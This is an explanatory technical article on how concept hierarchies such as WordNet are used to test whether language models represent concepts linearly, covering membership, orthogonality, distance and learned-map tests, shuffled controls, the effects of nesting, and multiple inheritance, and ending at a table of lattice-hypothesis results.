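# Which Structural Properties Make a Concept Hierarchy a Good Test of Linear Representation

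## Concept hierarchies and the linear tests run on them

A concept hierarchy is a set of categories ordered from general to specific, in which each category is a kind of, or a part of, the one above it. Biological classification is a familiar example, and a gazetteer that places Cairo in Egypt and Egypt in Northern Africa is another. Researchers test language models by checking whether they can recover an existing hierarchy from the model's vectors with simple linear operations, such as a dot product, a subtraction or multiplication by a matrix. Success supports the linear representation hypothesis, the informal idea that models encode concepts as directions in a vector space, but the strength of that support depends a good deal on which hierarchy the researchers chose.

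A small example carries most of the vocabulary:

```
organism
├── plant
└── animal
    ├── mammal
    │   └── dog
    └── bird
```

Animal is the parent of mammal and bird, which are its children and each other's siblings. Animal and organism are both ancestors of mammal, and organism, at the top, is the root. A category's depth is its number of steps from the root, so organism has depth 0 and dog has depth 3. The depth of a whole hierarchy is the number of steps in its longest path from the root, here also 3. The branching factor of a category is its number of children, which is 2 for animal and 1 for mammal. This hierarchy is a strict tree because every category except the root has exactly one parent. If "pet" were added under animal as a second parent of dog, dog would have multiple inheritance, and the hierarchy would be a directed acyclic graph (a network of one-way links without loops)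 rather than a strict tree.

Category size is the number of words or entities in a category, including those in its descendants. In a vocabulary of four nouns, "dog", "cat", "owl" and "oak", animal has size 3 and mammal has size 2. Much of the work on language models uses hierarchies from WordNet, a hand-built lexical database of English. Its nodes, called synsets, are sets of words that share one sense.

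### From words to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns the text so far into a vector λ(x). In Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, that vector has 2,048 numbers. The model also holds one fixed vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector. The dot product of the two is the token's score, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

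P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), summing over all tokens y′

The log of the odds between two tokens is therefore the difference of their scores, which gives "linear" a precise meaning. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) defines a vector as a linear representation of a concept if adding any positive multiple of it to the context vector raises the probability of that concept and leaves unchanged the probability of every concept that is subordinate to it or can vary independently of it (as a word's language can vary independently of the sex of the person it names). For example, adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the relative probability of mammals and birds.

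Measuring angles between vectors also requires a choice of coordinates, because transforming the unembedding space with an invertible matrix and reversing the transformation in the context space can change the angles without changing any probability. Park and colleagues fix the coordinates by whitening, which means they centre the unembedding vectors and rescale them so that the vocabulary as a whole varies equally in all directions. When they centred the vectors in Gemma-2B without whitening them, the right angles that their theory predicts did not appear. Below, g(y) is the whitened vector of token y.

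Unembedding vectors exist only for single tokens, so a name with several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", has none. Tests on such names use hidden states, the vectors a model computes at each layer as it processes a sentence.

### Membership tests

Park and colleagues define hierarchy solely by set inclusion. A category w is the set Y(w) of tokens that have the attribute. For example, Y(mammal) contains "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". A category z is subordinate to w when Y(z) ⊆ Y(w).

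They then prove that, if a linear representation ℓ_w of the category exists, one can choose the origin and the length of the vector so that

ℓ_w·g(y) = ‖ℓ_w‖² if y is in Y(w), and 0 if it is not.

Every member of a concept has the same projection on the concept's vector, so "cat" and "dog" project equally on the animal vector. If "dog" had the larger projection, adding the animal vector to the context would raise the score of "dog" by more than the score of "cat" and change the odds between them. But dog-versus-cat is subordinate to animal, and the definition of a linear representation doesn't allow the animal vector to change those odds. The same argument applies to any two non-members.

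Four invented tokens in four dimensions satisfy all of this:

| Token | Vector | Dot product with animal (2, 0, 0, 0) | With mammal (2, 1, 0, 0) | With bird (2, 0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, −4, 3) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| cat | (2, 1, −4, −1) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| owl | (2, −4, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| table | (0, 0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector to the context raises the scores of "dog", "cat" and "owl" by 4 each and leaves the score of "table" unchanged. The odds of "dog" against "table" therefore grow by a factor of e⁴, about 55, while the odds of "dog" against "owl" stay the same. The −4s are needed to cancel the animal component that an owl shares with a dog, so that the mammal direction gives exactly zero for an owl.

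A researcher estimates ℓ_w from some of the category's words, projects the held-out words onto it and divides by ‖ℓ_w‖². The result should be near 1 for members and near 0 for random words. A looser version requires only that a single direction separate members from everything else, even if the members' projections differ.

Park and colleagues represent a set of sibling concepts, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, by the polytope whose corners are the siblings' vectors. Under this definition, even an arbitrary set like {dog, sandwich, running} has a polytope, so they add a stronger result for natural sets. If the model can produce every possible split of probability among k mutually exclusive siblings, the corners form a simplex (a triangle for three siblings, a tetrahedron for four). They argue that the vectors of three such siblings cannot lie on one line, because moving along it to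 make the third sibling more likely would also change the odds between the other two.

### Parent-child orthogonality

The second family of tests compares a category with its parent. The prediction is that

cos(ℓ_child − ℓ_parent, ℓ_parent) ≈ 0,

where the cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and is zero when they stand at right angles. In the toy example mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 0, 0), and its dot product with animal is 0. Had the mammal vector been (3, 1, 0, 0), the difference would have been (1, 1, 0, 0) and the cosine about 0.71. A step from animal to mammal would then have made the output "more animal" as well as more mammalian.

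The prediction follows from equal projection. The difference vector (0, 1, 0, 0) has a dot product of 1 with "dog" and "cat", −4 with "owl" and 0 with "table", so adding it moves probability only between mammals and other animals. That choice is subordinate to animal, so moving along the animal vector must not change it. The animal vector and the difference vector are therefore perpendicular under the whitened inner product.

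Park and colleagues derive three companion statements. First, the animal vector is perpendicular to bird minus mammal. Second, the contrast between two parents is perpendicular to a contrast between children of one of them, so animal minus plant is perpendicular to bird minus mammal. Third, successive steps down a branch are perpendicular to each other, so animal minus organism is perpendicular to mammal minus animal. The third statement follows from the Pythagorean equation. By the basic prediction, the squared length of each difference equals the squared length of the lower vector minus that of the higher one. When the squared lengths for organism-to-animal and animal-to-mammal are added, the animal terms cancel, leaving the squared length for organism-to-mammal. The three differences therefore form a right triangle, with the right angle between the two successive steps.

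Siblings, by contrast, should have similar vectors because they share the parent's component. In the toy example, the cosine between mammal and bird is 4/5. Park and colleagues tested these predictions on more than 900 WordNet concepts, and their controls included shuffled vectors.

### Distance and depth tests

A membership test looks at one category and an orthogonality test at one link, or at two links in a row. Distance tests use the whole hierarchy at once. They come from the study of grammar: Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, wanted to know whether the models ELMo and BERT embed the parse tree of a sentence, the branching diagram of which word depends on which. They learned a matrix B such that, for the vectors h of any two words i and j,

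‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ the path length between i and j in the tree,

and, in a separate fit, a matrix for which ‖Bh_i‖² ≈ the depth of i. For the distance fit, gradient descent picks the B that minimises the average absolute gap between the two sides over all pairs in the training sentences. They squared the distances because this worked better in practice, and there is a geometric reason why it suits a strict tree.

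In the small hierarchy, suppose the model's vectors are organism (0, 0, 0, 7), plant (1, 0, 0, 5), animal (0, 1, 0, 2) and mammal (0, 1, 1, −2), where the fourth number represents something irrelevant, such as how common the word is. The matrix B can delete the fourth coordinate. The squared distance from plant to mammal is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which matches the length of the path from plant up to organism and down through animal to mammal. The squared length of mammal is 2, its depth. Without B, the fourth coordinate adds 49 to the squared distance between plant and mammal, so it no longer matches the path length.

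Recovering distances in a concept hierarchy with a linear transformation is a strict test, because one matrix must give the right distance for every pair of concepts, for mammal and plant as well as for mammal and its parent. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, cite work by Orhan and colleagues (2026) in which linear transformations of a language model's activations recovered distances in the WordNet graph.

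### Learned maps from child to parent

The last family looks for a single linear rule that takes any child to its parent. The simplest candidate is a fixed offset, as in the well-known word-vector analogy between king and queen and man and woman. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings*, tried offsets on Chinese word vectors and found that they worked only locally. The offset from "prawn" to "shrimp" resembled the one from "goldfish" to "fish", but the one from "carpenter" to "laborer" was quite different. They therefore learned a matrix Φ, choosing the one that minimises

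(1/N) Σ ‖Φx − y‖²

over N training pairs of a child x and an ancestor y.

A matrix can map words to their parent even when their offsets to it differ. Suppose "dog" is (2, 1, 3), "cat" is (2, 1, −1) and their parent "mammal" is (2, 1, 0). The offset to "mammal" is (0, 0, −3) for "dog" and (0, 0, 1) for "cat", but a matrix that sets the third coordinate to zero maps both words exactly to "mammal". One matrix was still too rigid for real vocabulary, and Fu and colleagues did better when they grouped their 15,247 training pairs into clusters with similar offsets and fitted a separate matrix to each cluster.

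Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, extended the method to current models and to names of several tokens. Their map is R(s) = Ws + b, where s is the child's vector. Each depth in each domain, such as the step from country to region, has its own W and b. They compute W by averaging Jacobians rather than by regression. These matrices describe how the model's later-layer output responds to small changes in s, so W approximates the model's own computation. Running the map backwards from a parent gives a direction for that parent, and the test assigns each child to the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's vector.

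On parts of each hierarchy held out of training, accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.52 for research topics to 0.93 for organizations. These figures cover only facts that the model had already answered correctly in a multiple-choice quiz, so they measure how the model stores those facts. In one mistake, the method correctly put the dolphin under Cetacea but then put Cetacea under fish.

### What a passed test is worth

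A pass is evidence only to the extent that the test would have failed had the structure been absent. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

P(pass | the structure is linear) / P(pass | it is not)

Take a test that models pass 95% of the time when the structure is linear and 90% of the time when it is not. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and someone who began at even odds should end at 51%. The pass has told that person almost nothing. Lower the 90% to 5% and the ratio becomes 19, which takes the same person to 95%. An informative test is one with a ratio far above 1. (A failure on the first test would actually say more than a pass, since it halves the odds, but failures there are rare whichever hypothesis is true.)

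Researchers have to estimate the denominator of that fraction with controls. One is the shuffled control, which randomly reassigns the vectors to words and reruns the test on the same hierarchy. Another is an untrained network. Hewitt and Manning passed word vectors through a randomly initialised layer and still recovered 59.8% of parse-tree links, compared with 82.5% for the best layer of BERT. The random layer would therefore have passed a test for syntax with a threshold of 55%.

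A test of linear representation also needs a definite alternative to compare against. Nava and Wyart built theoretical word vectors from the single assumption that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often in text. As in language models, the difference between a child's vector and its parent's was nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector, while randomly chosen parents gave cosines well away from zero. The orthogonality found in language models is therefore decent evidence that the vectors contain a hierarchy, but hardly any evidence against the view that the hierarchy is a by-product of word statistics.

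The choice of hierarchy can change either half of the ratio for some tests and not others. If dog gains its second parent, pet, a membership test is unaffected because it checks the set of pets and the set of mammals separately. A distance test has a new target to fit, because dog is now one step from pet instead of three. A learned map cannot match both parents, because Φx is a single point. Fu and colleagues had this problem with "dragonfly", which their thesaurus listed under both "insect" and "animal", and they put the two pairs in separate clusters. Small categories can instead limit the membership test. If a category has ten words and the researcher fits its vector on seven, that test has only three left to check, but a distance test that uses one vector per category can still run.

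## Results that follow from nesting alone

Every mammal is an animal, so the words under "mammal" are also words under "animal". Every hierarchy has this nesting. When researchers estimate each category's vector from its words, the parent's and child's vectors come partly from the same data. This overlap alone produces some of the geometry that the linear theory predicts, even when the word vectors are random.

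### The WordNet experiment

Park and colleagues included a control in their experiment that shows the effect. For each WordNet synset, they collected all the words in the synset and its descendants, then added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets.

They estimated each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that looks for a direction along which the members of a group lie close together and far from everything else. If m is the mean of the category's whitened vectors and C is their covariance matrix, the estimate is

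ℓ = (u·m)u, where u is the unit vector in the direction of C⁺m.

Multiplying by C⁺, a pseudo-inverse of C, gives less weight to the directions in which the members differ, so "cat" and "dog" have similar projections. Park and colleagues tried the mean m, a simpler estimate, and found that the projections scattered more widely.

For the membership test, they fitted each category's vector on 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. Only the held-out words provide evidence, because the average projection of the fitted words is exactly 1 for any set of vectors (ℓ·m = (u·m)² = ‖ℓ‖²). For most noun synsets, the projections of the held-out words were close to 1, while those of random words were close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out projections also fell to about 0. The verbs gave similar results, and so did the nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta.

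Nesting doesn't undermine this result, because the test examines each category separately, using words left out of the fit. A smaller problem is that the word lists include inflected forms, so "dog" can be among the fitted words and "dogs" among the held-out ones. Shuffling separates the two forms, so some of the gap between real and shuffled vectors may come from near-duplicates rather than from the category.

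Park and colleagues also checked how a category vector would change the model's output. They took the difference between two parents' vectors, scaled it to length 1, added it to the context vector and calculated the change in the log-odds between pairs of words. The entries below are means and standard deviations over all pairs.

| Vector added | Change between the two parents | Children compared | Change between the children |
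|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

Adding the plant-to-animal vector multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by roughly 170 and leaves the odds between mammals and reptiles unchanged on average. But the change in log odds has a standard deviation of 1.22 across mammal-reptile pairs, so the odds for a particular pair typically rise or fall by a factor of about three. The definition of a linear representation requires the odds to stay the same for every pair. Two random tokens from the whole vocabulary differ along any fixed direction with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the vector disturbs the choice between a mammal and a reptile nearly as much as the choice between two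 random tokens.

The averages are weaker evidence than they look. The change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between the two words' vectors, so it is the same in every context. For this table, Park and colleagues also fitted the vectors on all the words. If they had used category means, the average change between the parents would equal the distance between the two means, which is positive for any two lists of words and would be about 3.7 for two random lists of 300 words each. The average change between the children would be near zero for random vectors too, for the reason derived below. A shuffled version of the table would therefore have been useful, but the paper doesn't include one.

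A shuffled version of the parent-child orthogonality test shows the effect of nesting. When Park and colleagues estimated each category from all of its words, the cosine was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, both before and after they shuffled the vectors. They then estimated each synset from a separate random 70% of its words, so that a word could contribute to the estimate for mammal without contributing to the one for animal. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to what they put at −0.2 for the shuffled ones. The test on two successive steps down a branch gave the same pattern.

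### Why random vectors pass

An appendix to the paper explains the shuffled result with category means, which are close to the discriminant-analysis estimates. Take a meaningless child category {dog, sandwich, running} and a parent that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Give each word a random vector in d dimensions. Each vector then has a squared length of about d, and the dot product of any two is close to zero by comparison. The child's mean is the sum of three vectors divided by 3, and the parent's mean is the sum of six divided by 6. Only a word's product with itself contributes, so

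child mean · parent mean = 3d / (3 × 6) = d/6

parent mean · parent mean = 6d / (6 × 6) = d/6.

The products child mean · parent mean and parent mean · parent mean are equal. Subtracting the second from the first gives (child mean − parent mean) · parent mean = 0, so child mean − parent mean is at a right angle to the parent mean. This doesn't depend on the words' semantics or on the sizes 3 and 6. If the parent has N words, both products are d/N for a child of any size.

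Unrelated random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, but that alone doesn't produce the right angle between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector. If child and parent are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine in the test is −1/√2, or about −0.71, so the pair clearly fails. This is also why Park and colleagues got cosines far from zero when they gave each category a randomly chosen parent. To pass, the child's projection on the parent has to be as long as the parent, and shared words produce this match.

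### The size of the parent

Drawing an independent sample for each category breaks the match, and the size of the mismatch depends on how much larger the parent is than the child. The paper has no formula for this. The calculation below extends the derivation for means and does not come from a published source.

Let the child have n words and the parent r times as many, and draw a fraction q of each list independently. It is convenient to measure dot products in units of d/(rn), the value that both products had before. On average,

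- child mean · parent mean = 1
- parent mean · parent mean = 1/q
- child mean · child mean = r/q

The first is unchanged because the samples share q²n words on average, and the product of the sample sizes has shrunk by the same factor q². The second has grown because the parent's mean now averages fewer random vectors, so less cancels out and the mean is longer. The child's projection on the parent therefore falls short of the parent's length, and the cosine in the test becomes

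(1 − 1/q) / √((1/q)(r/q + 1/q − 2)).

When q = 1, the numerator is zero and the angle is again a right angle. The table below shows how the expected cosine for shuffled vectors depends on r when q = 0.7, as in the experiment. The last column compares this cosine with random scatter. The cosine of two unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.02.

| Parent's size relative to the child (r) | Expected cosine | Standard deviations from zero |
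|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 17.5 |
| 3 | −0.19 | 8.4 |
| 10 | −0.10 | 4.4 |
| 100 | −0.03 | 1.4 |

Park and colleagues' figure of −0.2 corresponds to r of about 2.65, a plausible size for a parent with a few children. (They used discriminant analysis rather than means, so the agreement is only a rough check.)

For large parents the cosine is roughly −(1 − q)/√r, and the control loses its power. If a category of 50 words sits directly under one of 5,000, the expected cosine for the shuffled vectors is −0.03. On a single link this can't be distinguished from zero, so a cosine of zero for the real vectors wouldn't set them apart from the shuffled ones. Averaging over many such links would make the −0.03 detectable, but a bias of a few hundredths in the real vectors would then matter too. The minimum of 50 words per synset doesn't help, because it limits how small the child can be but not how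 large the parent can be.

A hierarchy in which parents are a few times the size of their children avoids the problem. In other hierarchies, the researcher can draw the parent's sample from words that are not in the child's sample. The first product is then 0 instead of 1, and with the same sample sizes, the expected cosine at r = 100 becomes about −0.10.

### Emotions and nonsense

Other researchers noticed that the first version of the paper had no shuffled controls. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the original code on two new sets of categories. One set was six emotions, such as joy, sadness and anger, with word lists from ChatGPT. The other was five nonsense categories of around 100 unrelated words each. The first nonsense category began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

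The nonsense categories reproduced the published pictures. The words in each category lined up along its vector much as mammal words had, and the category vectors formed the corners of a simplex. In a longer follow-up, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the model's unembedding vectors with random ones and found the same geometry for the animal categories. They concluded that the orthogonality and polytope results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

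The polytope result is the easiest to dismiss. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and three random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never do. The size of the figure is more informative than its shape. A reader of the first post repeated the experiment with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again got simplices, but their corners were nearer the centre than those of the animal categories. Averaging explains the difference. A whitened vector has a typical length of √2048, about 45, and the mean of 100 unrelated ones has a length of about 4.5. When the words share a component, averaging doesn't shrink that component, so the mean is longer.

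Park, the paper's first author, replied that the theory also predicts that the words themselves should fall close to the corners. That is a real prediction as long as the words are held out. Shuffled held-out words projected to about 0, so held-out words from a nonsense category should collect near the centre of the plot and leave the corners empty.

The plots of individual words have a related weakness. In one of the paper's main figures, the mammal words lie in the quadrant that is positive for both animal and mammal. A reader of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* pointed out that these words were almost bound to fall there because they had helped to determine both axes. The same is true of the nonsense categories, where the words in one random list are also in the combined list of all five.

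Golechha and colleagues illustrate the orthogonality claim with six letters whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and make a the only "lant". The blegg vector is a + b + c and the lant vector is a, and they state that blegg is perpendicular to lant minus blegg. This is wrong as written, since the dot product is 1 − 3 = −2. Dividing the blegg vector by 3 makes it a mean and fixes the example, since the dot product becomes 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. This small correction shows again that the result requires the parent's vector to be an average over a set that contains the child, as well as perpendicular word vectors.

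The first post raised a different kind of objection with its emotion categories. It expected the vectors for joy and sadness to point in opposite directions because the two are opposites, but it reported that sadness was perpendicular to sadness minus joy. Park replied that the plot had not used a vector for joy. When he estimated one from the post's word lists, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and sadness minus joy was 0.68, far from a right angle. The theory doesn't predict a right angle here either, since joy and sadness are siblings.

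The follow-up argued more carefully that the individual joy words should have negative projections on the sadness vector, but are instead spread around zero. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts zero for any non-member. But it gives reason to doubt that whitened vectors describe opposites well, which matters particularly to anyone who wants to steer a model from sad to joyful by moving along a single direction.

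Park conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the second version of the paper added the shuffled vectors and the independent samples. Random vectors with full nesting also pass the orthogonality test in Park and colleagues' own plot, so the two sides agree on the central fact. The ablations therefore count against every result that depends on words used in the fit: the plots of words, the simplices, and the right angles estimated from complete word lists. Neither post ran the held-out membership test on its categories or estimated their right angles from independent samples, so the ablations don't count against those two results, and "trivially true" is too strong a description of them.

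### Real categories under invented parents

Even so, the independent-sample result does not fully support Park and colleagues' conclusion that the orthogonality reflects semantic structure. Sampling also lowers the child's projection relative to the parent's length for real vectors, by an absolute amount similar to that for random vectors. The cosine barely changes for real vectors because the mean of a real category is much longer than the mean of a random one, so a similar shortfall has less effect on the angle. The control shows only that the words in each category have something in common, which the held-out membership test had already established.

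The test doesn't detect whether the parent is a sensible one. Suppose tools, fruits and planets are equally large categories with means (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and someone invents a parent for them, whose mean is then (1, 1, 1). Tools minus the parent is (2, −1, −1), and its dot product with the parent is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. If the words in each category are fairly alike, independent samples of the same category will have nearly the same mean, and this arbitrary hierarchy will pass.

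The example doesn't need to be symmetric. Suppose the mean for tools is (6, 0, 0), so the parent's mean is (2, 1, 1). The three dot products are then 6, −3 and −3. Individual links may not be at right angles, but the products for all the children of one parent always sum to zero (weighted by size, if the children differ in size), because the parent's mean is the average of theirs. Shuffling the words doesn't test for this. A stricter control would keep the real categories and shuffle which ones share a parent, estimating each new parent from its new children's words. Comparing a category with another category's parent, as in the random-parent control, fails for the reason given earlier. The independent-sample test doesn't rule out word statistics as the source either, since Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence vectors pass it.

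The same arithmetic applies to more recent measurements. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) represented each concept by the mean of its members in 25 vision models and 19 language models. The average cosine between child and parent was 0.72, and the child minus the parent was perpendicular to the parent. The cosine between two siblings, each with the parent subtracted, was about −0.30.

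If a parent's members include those of its children, the last two figures could come from averaging alone. The differences between the means of k equally large siblings and their common mean add up to zero. If those differences are also equally long, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(k − 1), or −0.33 for four siblings. The figures are stronger evidence if the parent's mean comes from separate examples.

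Similarity between siblings is harder to get from nesting when the parent isn't subtracted. Mammal and bird have almost no words in common, so their means share almost no data. Park and colleagues compared the vectors of all pairs of noun categories and found that the cosines followed distance in WordNet, with high values for siblings as well as for parents and children. After shuffling, categories were still similar to their ancestors but no longer to their siblings. Inventing a parent wouldn't produce sibling similarity either, because putting tools and fruits under one heading doesn't change the angle between them. The comparison requires siblings with separate members, because two random categories of 50 words that share ten of them already have an expected cosine of 10/50, or 0.2.

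## Strict trees and multiple inheritance

Giving dog a second parent, pet, doesn't affect membership tests, but it changes the path lengths that distances must match in a distance test. Squared distances between points can reproduce the path lengths of any strict tree, but of only some graphs with multiple inheritance. On the other graphs, a distance test can fail no matter which model is tested.

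### Why every tree fits

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, proved that any tree with n nodes fits exactly into n − 1 dimensions if squared distance stands for path length. The proof is a recipe. Put the root at the origin, give every other node its own direction e of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and set

f(node) = f(parent) + e_node.

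A path of m links is then m unit steps, all at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between its ends is exactly m. In the earlier example of a distance test, the vectors for organism, plant, animal and mammal follow this construction once B has deleted the fourth coordinate.

Unsquared Euclidean distance can't match tree distance when a parent has three children. Each child should be 1 from the parent and 2 from each of the other children, so the parent must be the midpoint between the first child and the second, and also between the first and the third. That puts the second and third children at the same point. Coenen and colleagues also showed that for any exponent below 2, an exact match is impossible if a parent has enough children, so 2 is the smallest exponent that works for every tree.

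An exact fit does need all n − 1 dimensions. Gemma-2B's vectors can therefore hold an exact tree of at most 2,049 nodes, far fewer than WordNet's noun hierarchy contains. An approximate fit is much easier. Coenen and colleagues replaced the perpendicular directions with random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. The squared distance across m links then averages m, with a standard deviation of m√(2/d) in d dimensions, or about 3% of m in Gemma-2B. (The paper prints √(m/2k), which doesn't follow from its own set-up.)

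Small trees have the opposite problem. If there are no more concepts than dimensions, the concept vectors will usually be linearly independent, so some matrix B maps them exactly to the tree positions, whatever the words mean. Shuffled vectors fit just as well, so only concepts left out of the fit provide evidence.

### Two concepts with the same two parents

A single concept with two parents and a shared grandparent still fits:

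```
     animal
     /    \
 mammal   pet
     \    /
      dog
```

If animal is at (0, 0), mammal at (1, 0), pet at (0, 1) and dog at (1, 1), the four links form a square with sides of length 1. Each diagonal has a squared length of 2, which equals the number of steps from animal to dog and from mammal to pet.

Now add "cat" under the same two parents. It too must be one step from mammal, one step from pet and two from animal, and the only point that meets all three conditions is the corner where dog already is. Dog and cat should be two steps apart, so the fit fails. More dimensions don't help, as one can check without coordinates:

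- Mammal and pet have a squared distance of 2, so each has a squared distance of 1/2 from their midpoint.
- Animal, dog and cat are all two steps from one another, so they form an equilateral triangle whose squared sides are 2. Each corner has a squared distance of 2/3 from the centre.
- For any two groups of points, the average squared distance between the groups is the sum of these two averages plus the squared distance between the centres. Here that is at least 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6.

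All six links run between the two groups and should have a squared length of 1, so no arrangement of the five points works, and therefore no matrix B. The same sum rules out a single concept with three parents under one grandparent.

Hewitt and Manning's criterion is the average absolute gap between squared distance and path length. With two shared children, the best possible fit under this criterion gets nine of the ten distances exactly right but sets the squared distance between mammal and pet to 4/3 instead of 2. With nine shared children, that squared distance falls to 0.4, so categories with many common children end up much too close together. The average gap over all pairs still falls, from 0.067 with two shared children to 0.024 with nine, even though the error for the two parents grows.

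A higher power would help a little. Cubed distances can match the path lengths of the five-node graph, and a large enough power can match those of any graph. But as the power increases, the required distances between concepts become more nearly equal, so the test can detect little of the hierarchy's structure.

Multiple inheritance also complicates scoring. Hewitt and Manning turned predicted distances back into links by computing a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points with the least total distance. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) still uses this procedure. A tree always has one link fewer than it has nodes, so even perfect distances would recover only four of the six links in the five-node graph with dog and cat. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied Hewitt and Manning's paper, raised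 the possibility of finding other kinds of graph in the same way. With multiple inheritance, researchers would have to change both the target and the score.

### Adding up the ancestors

The recipe for trees extends to concepts with multiple parents and keeps membership exact. Every category gets its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and each concept's vector is the sum of its own direction and those of all its ancestors. In a strict tree, this is the same embedding as before. If dog has two parents, mammal and pet, its vector is animal + mammal + pet + dog. The projection on the pet direction is 1 for every concept at or below pet and 0 for everything else, no matter how many other parents a concept has.

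Parent-child orthogonality also holds when dog has two parents, mammal and pet. Subtracting the mammal vector from the dog vector leaves the pet and dog components, which are perpendicular to the mammal vector, the sum of the animal and mammal components. The same is true for dog and pet. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' theory, which does not require each concept to have a single parent.

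One of their companion predictions needs care. In a strict tree, mammal minus pet would be perpendicular to dog minus whale, a contrast between two of mammal's children. Here dog is also a pet, so the dot product is −1 and the cosine about −0.41. This isn't a failure of linearity, because moving towards pets ought to make "dog" more likely relative to "whale". The test has to use children that don't also belong to the other parent.

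Squared distance now counts the ancestors that two concepts don't share, with each concept counted as its own ancestor, and no longer matches the number of steps:

| Pair | Steps | Squared distance | Ancestors not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal, mammal | 1 | 1 | mammal |
| mammal, pet | 2 | 2 | mammal, pet |
| dog, cat | 2 | 2 | dog, cat |
| mammal, dog | 1 | 2 | pet, dog |
| animal, dog | 2 | 3 | mammal, pet, dog |

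A model that stored its concepts this way would pass every membership test, but its distances from dog to dog's parents would be wrong by a factor of two. That error would depend on the choice of target (steps or ancestors) and would not be evidence against linear representation.

### The Lattice Representation Hypothesis

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) treats overlap between categories as the normal case. It describes a category by both its members and the attributes they share, following Formal Concept Analysis, a mathematical method for deriving concepts from a table of objects and attributes. In this method, a concept pairs a set of objects with all the attributes they share, and the set must include every object that has all of those attributes.

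Suppose that, in the table, dogs, cats and whales give milk, and dogs, cats and goldfish live with people. There are four concepts: the milk-givers, the animals that live with people, the dogs and cats that do both, and the set of all four animals. They form a lattice, which means that any two concepts have a most general concept below both (their meet) and a most specific one above both (their join). The meet of the milk-givers and the animals that live with people is {dog, cat}. A strict tree would not allow this overlap, because two categories in a tree can share a member only if one contains the other.

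The geometry comes from giving each attribute m a direction ℓ_m and a threshold τ_m. An object with vector v has the attribute if

v·ℓ_m ≥ τ_m.

The points that meet this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of its attributes overlap. If the horizontal axis represents giving milk, the vertical axis represents living with people, and both thresholds are zero, then milk-givers occupy the right half of the plane and animals that live with people occupy the upper half. Dogs and cats belong in the upper right quarter, which can hold any number of concepts, whereas the square had only one free corner.

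Xiong proves that thresholds of this kind always produce a lattice. The theorem holds for any table of objects and attributes, including one made from random vectors and random directions, so it isn't evidence about language models. That evidence has to come from two experiments, one testing whether half-spaces recover real attributes and the other testing whether the attributes recover WordNet's "is a kind of" relation.

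WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong has GPT-4o list them for each domain (such as "can fly" or "lays eggs" for animals) and label which objects have each one. An object's vector is the average of a model's last hidden states over the object's synonyms. Discriminant analysis gives each attribute's direction, and the threshold lies halfway between the average projections of objects with and without the attribute. For the second experiment, Xiong computes each concept's projections on all the attribute directions and infers that A is a kind of B if A scores high on the attributes that are strong in B. The results below are for LLaMA-3.1-8B. F1 combines precision and recall into one percentage.

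| Domain | Objects | Attributes | F1 for attributes | F1 for "is a kind of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 | 77.1 |
| Plant | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 | 70.4 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 | 75.4 |
| Event | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 | 69.6 |

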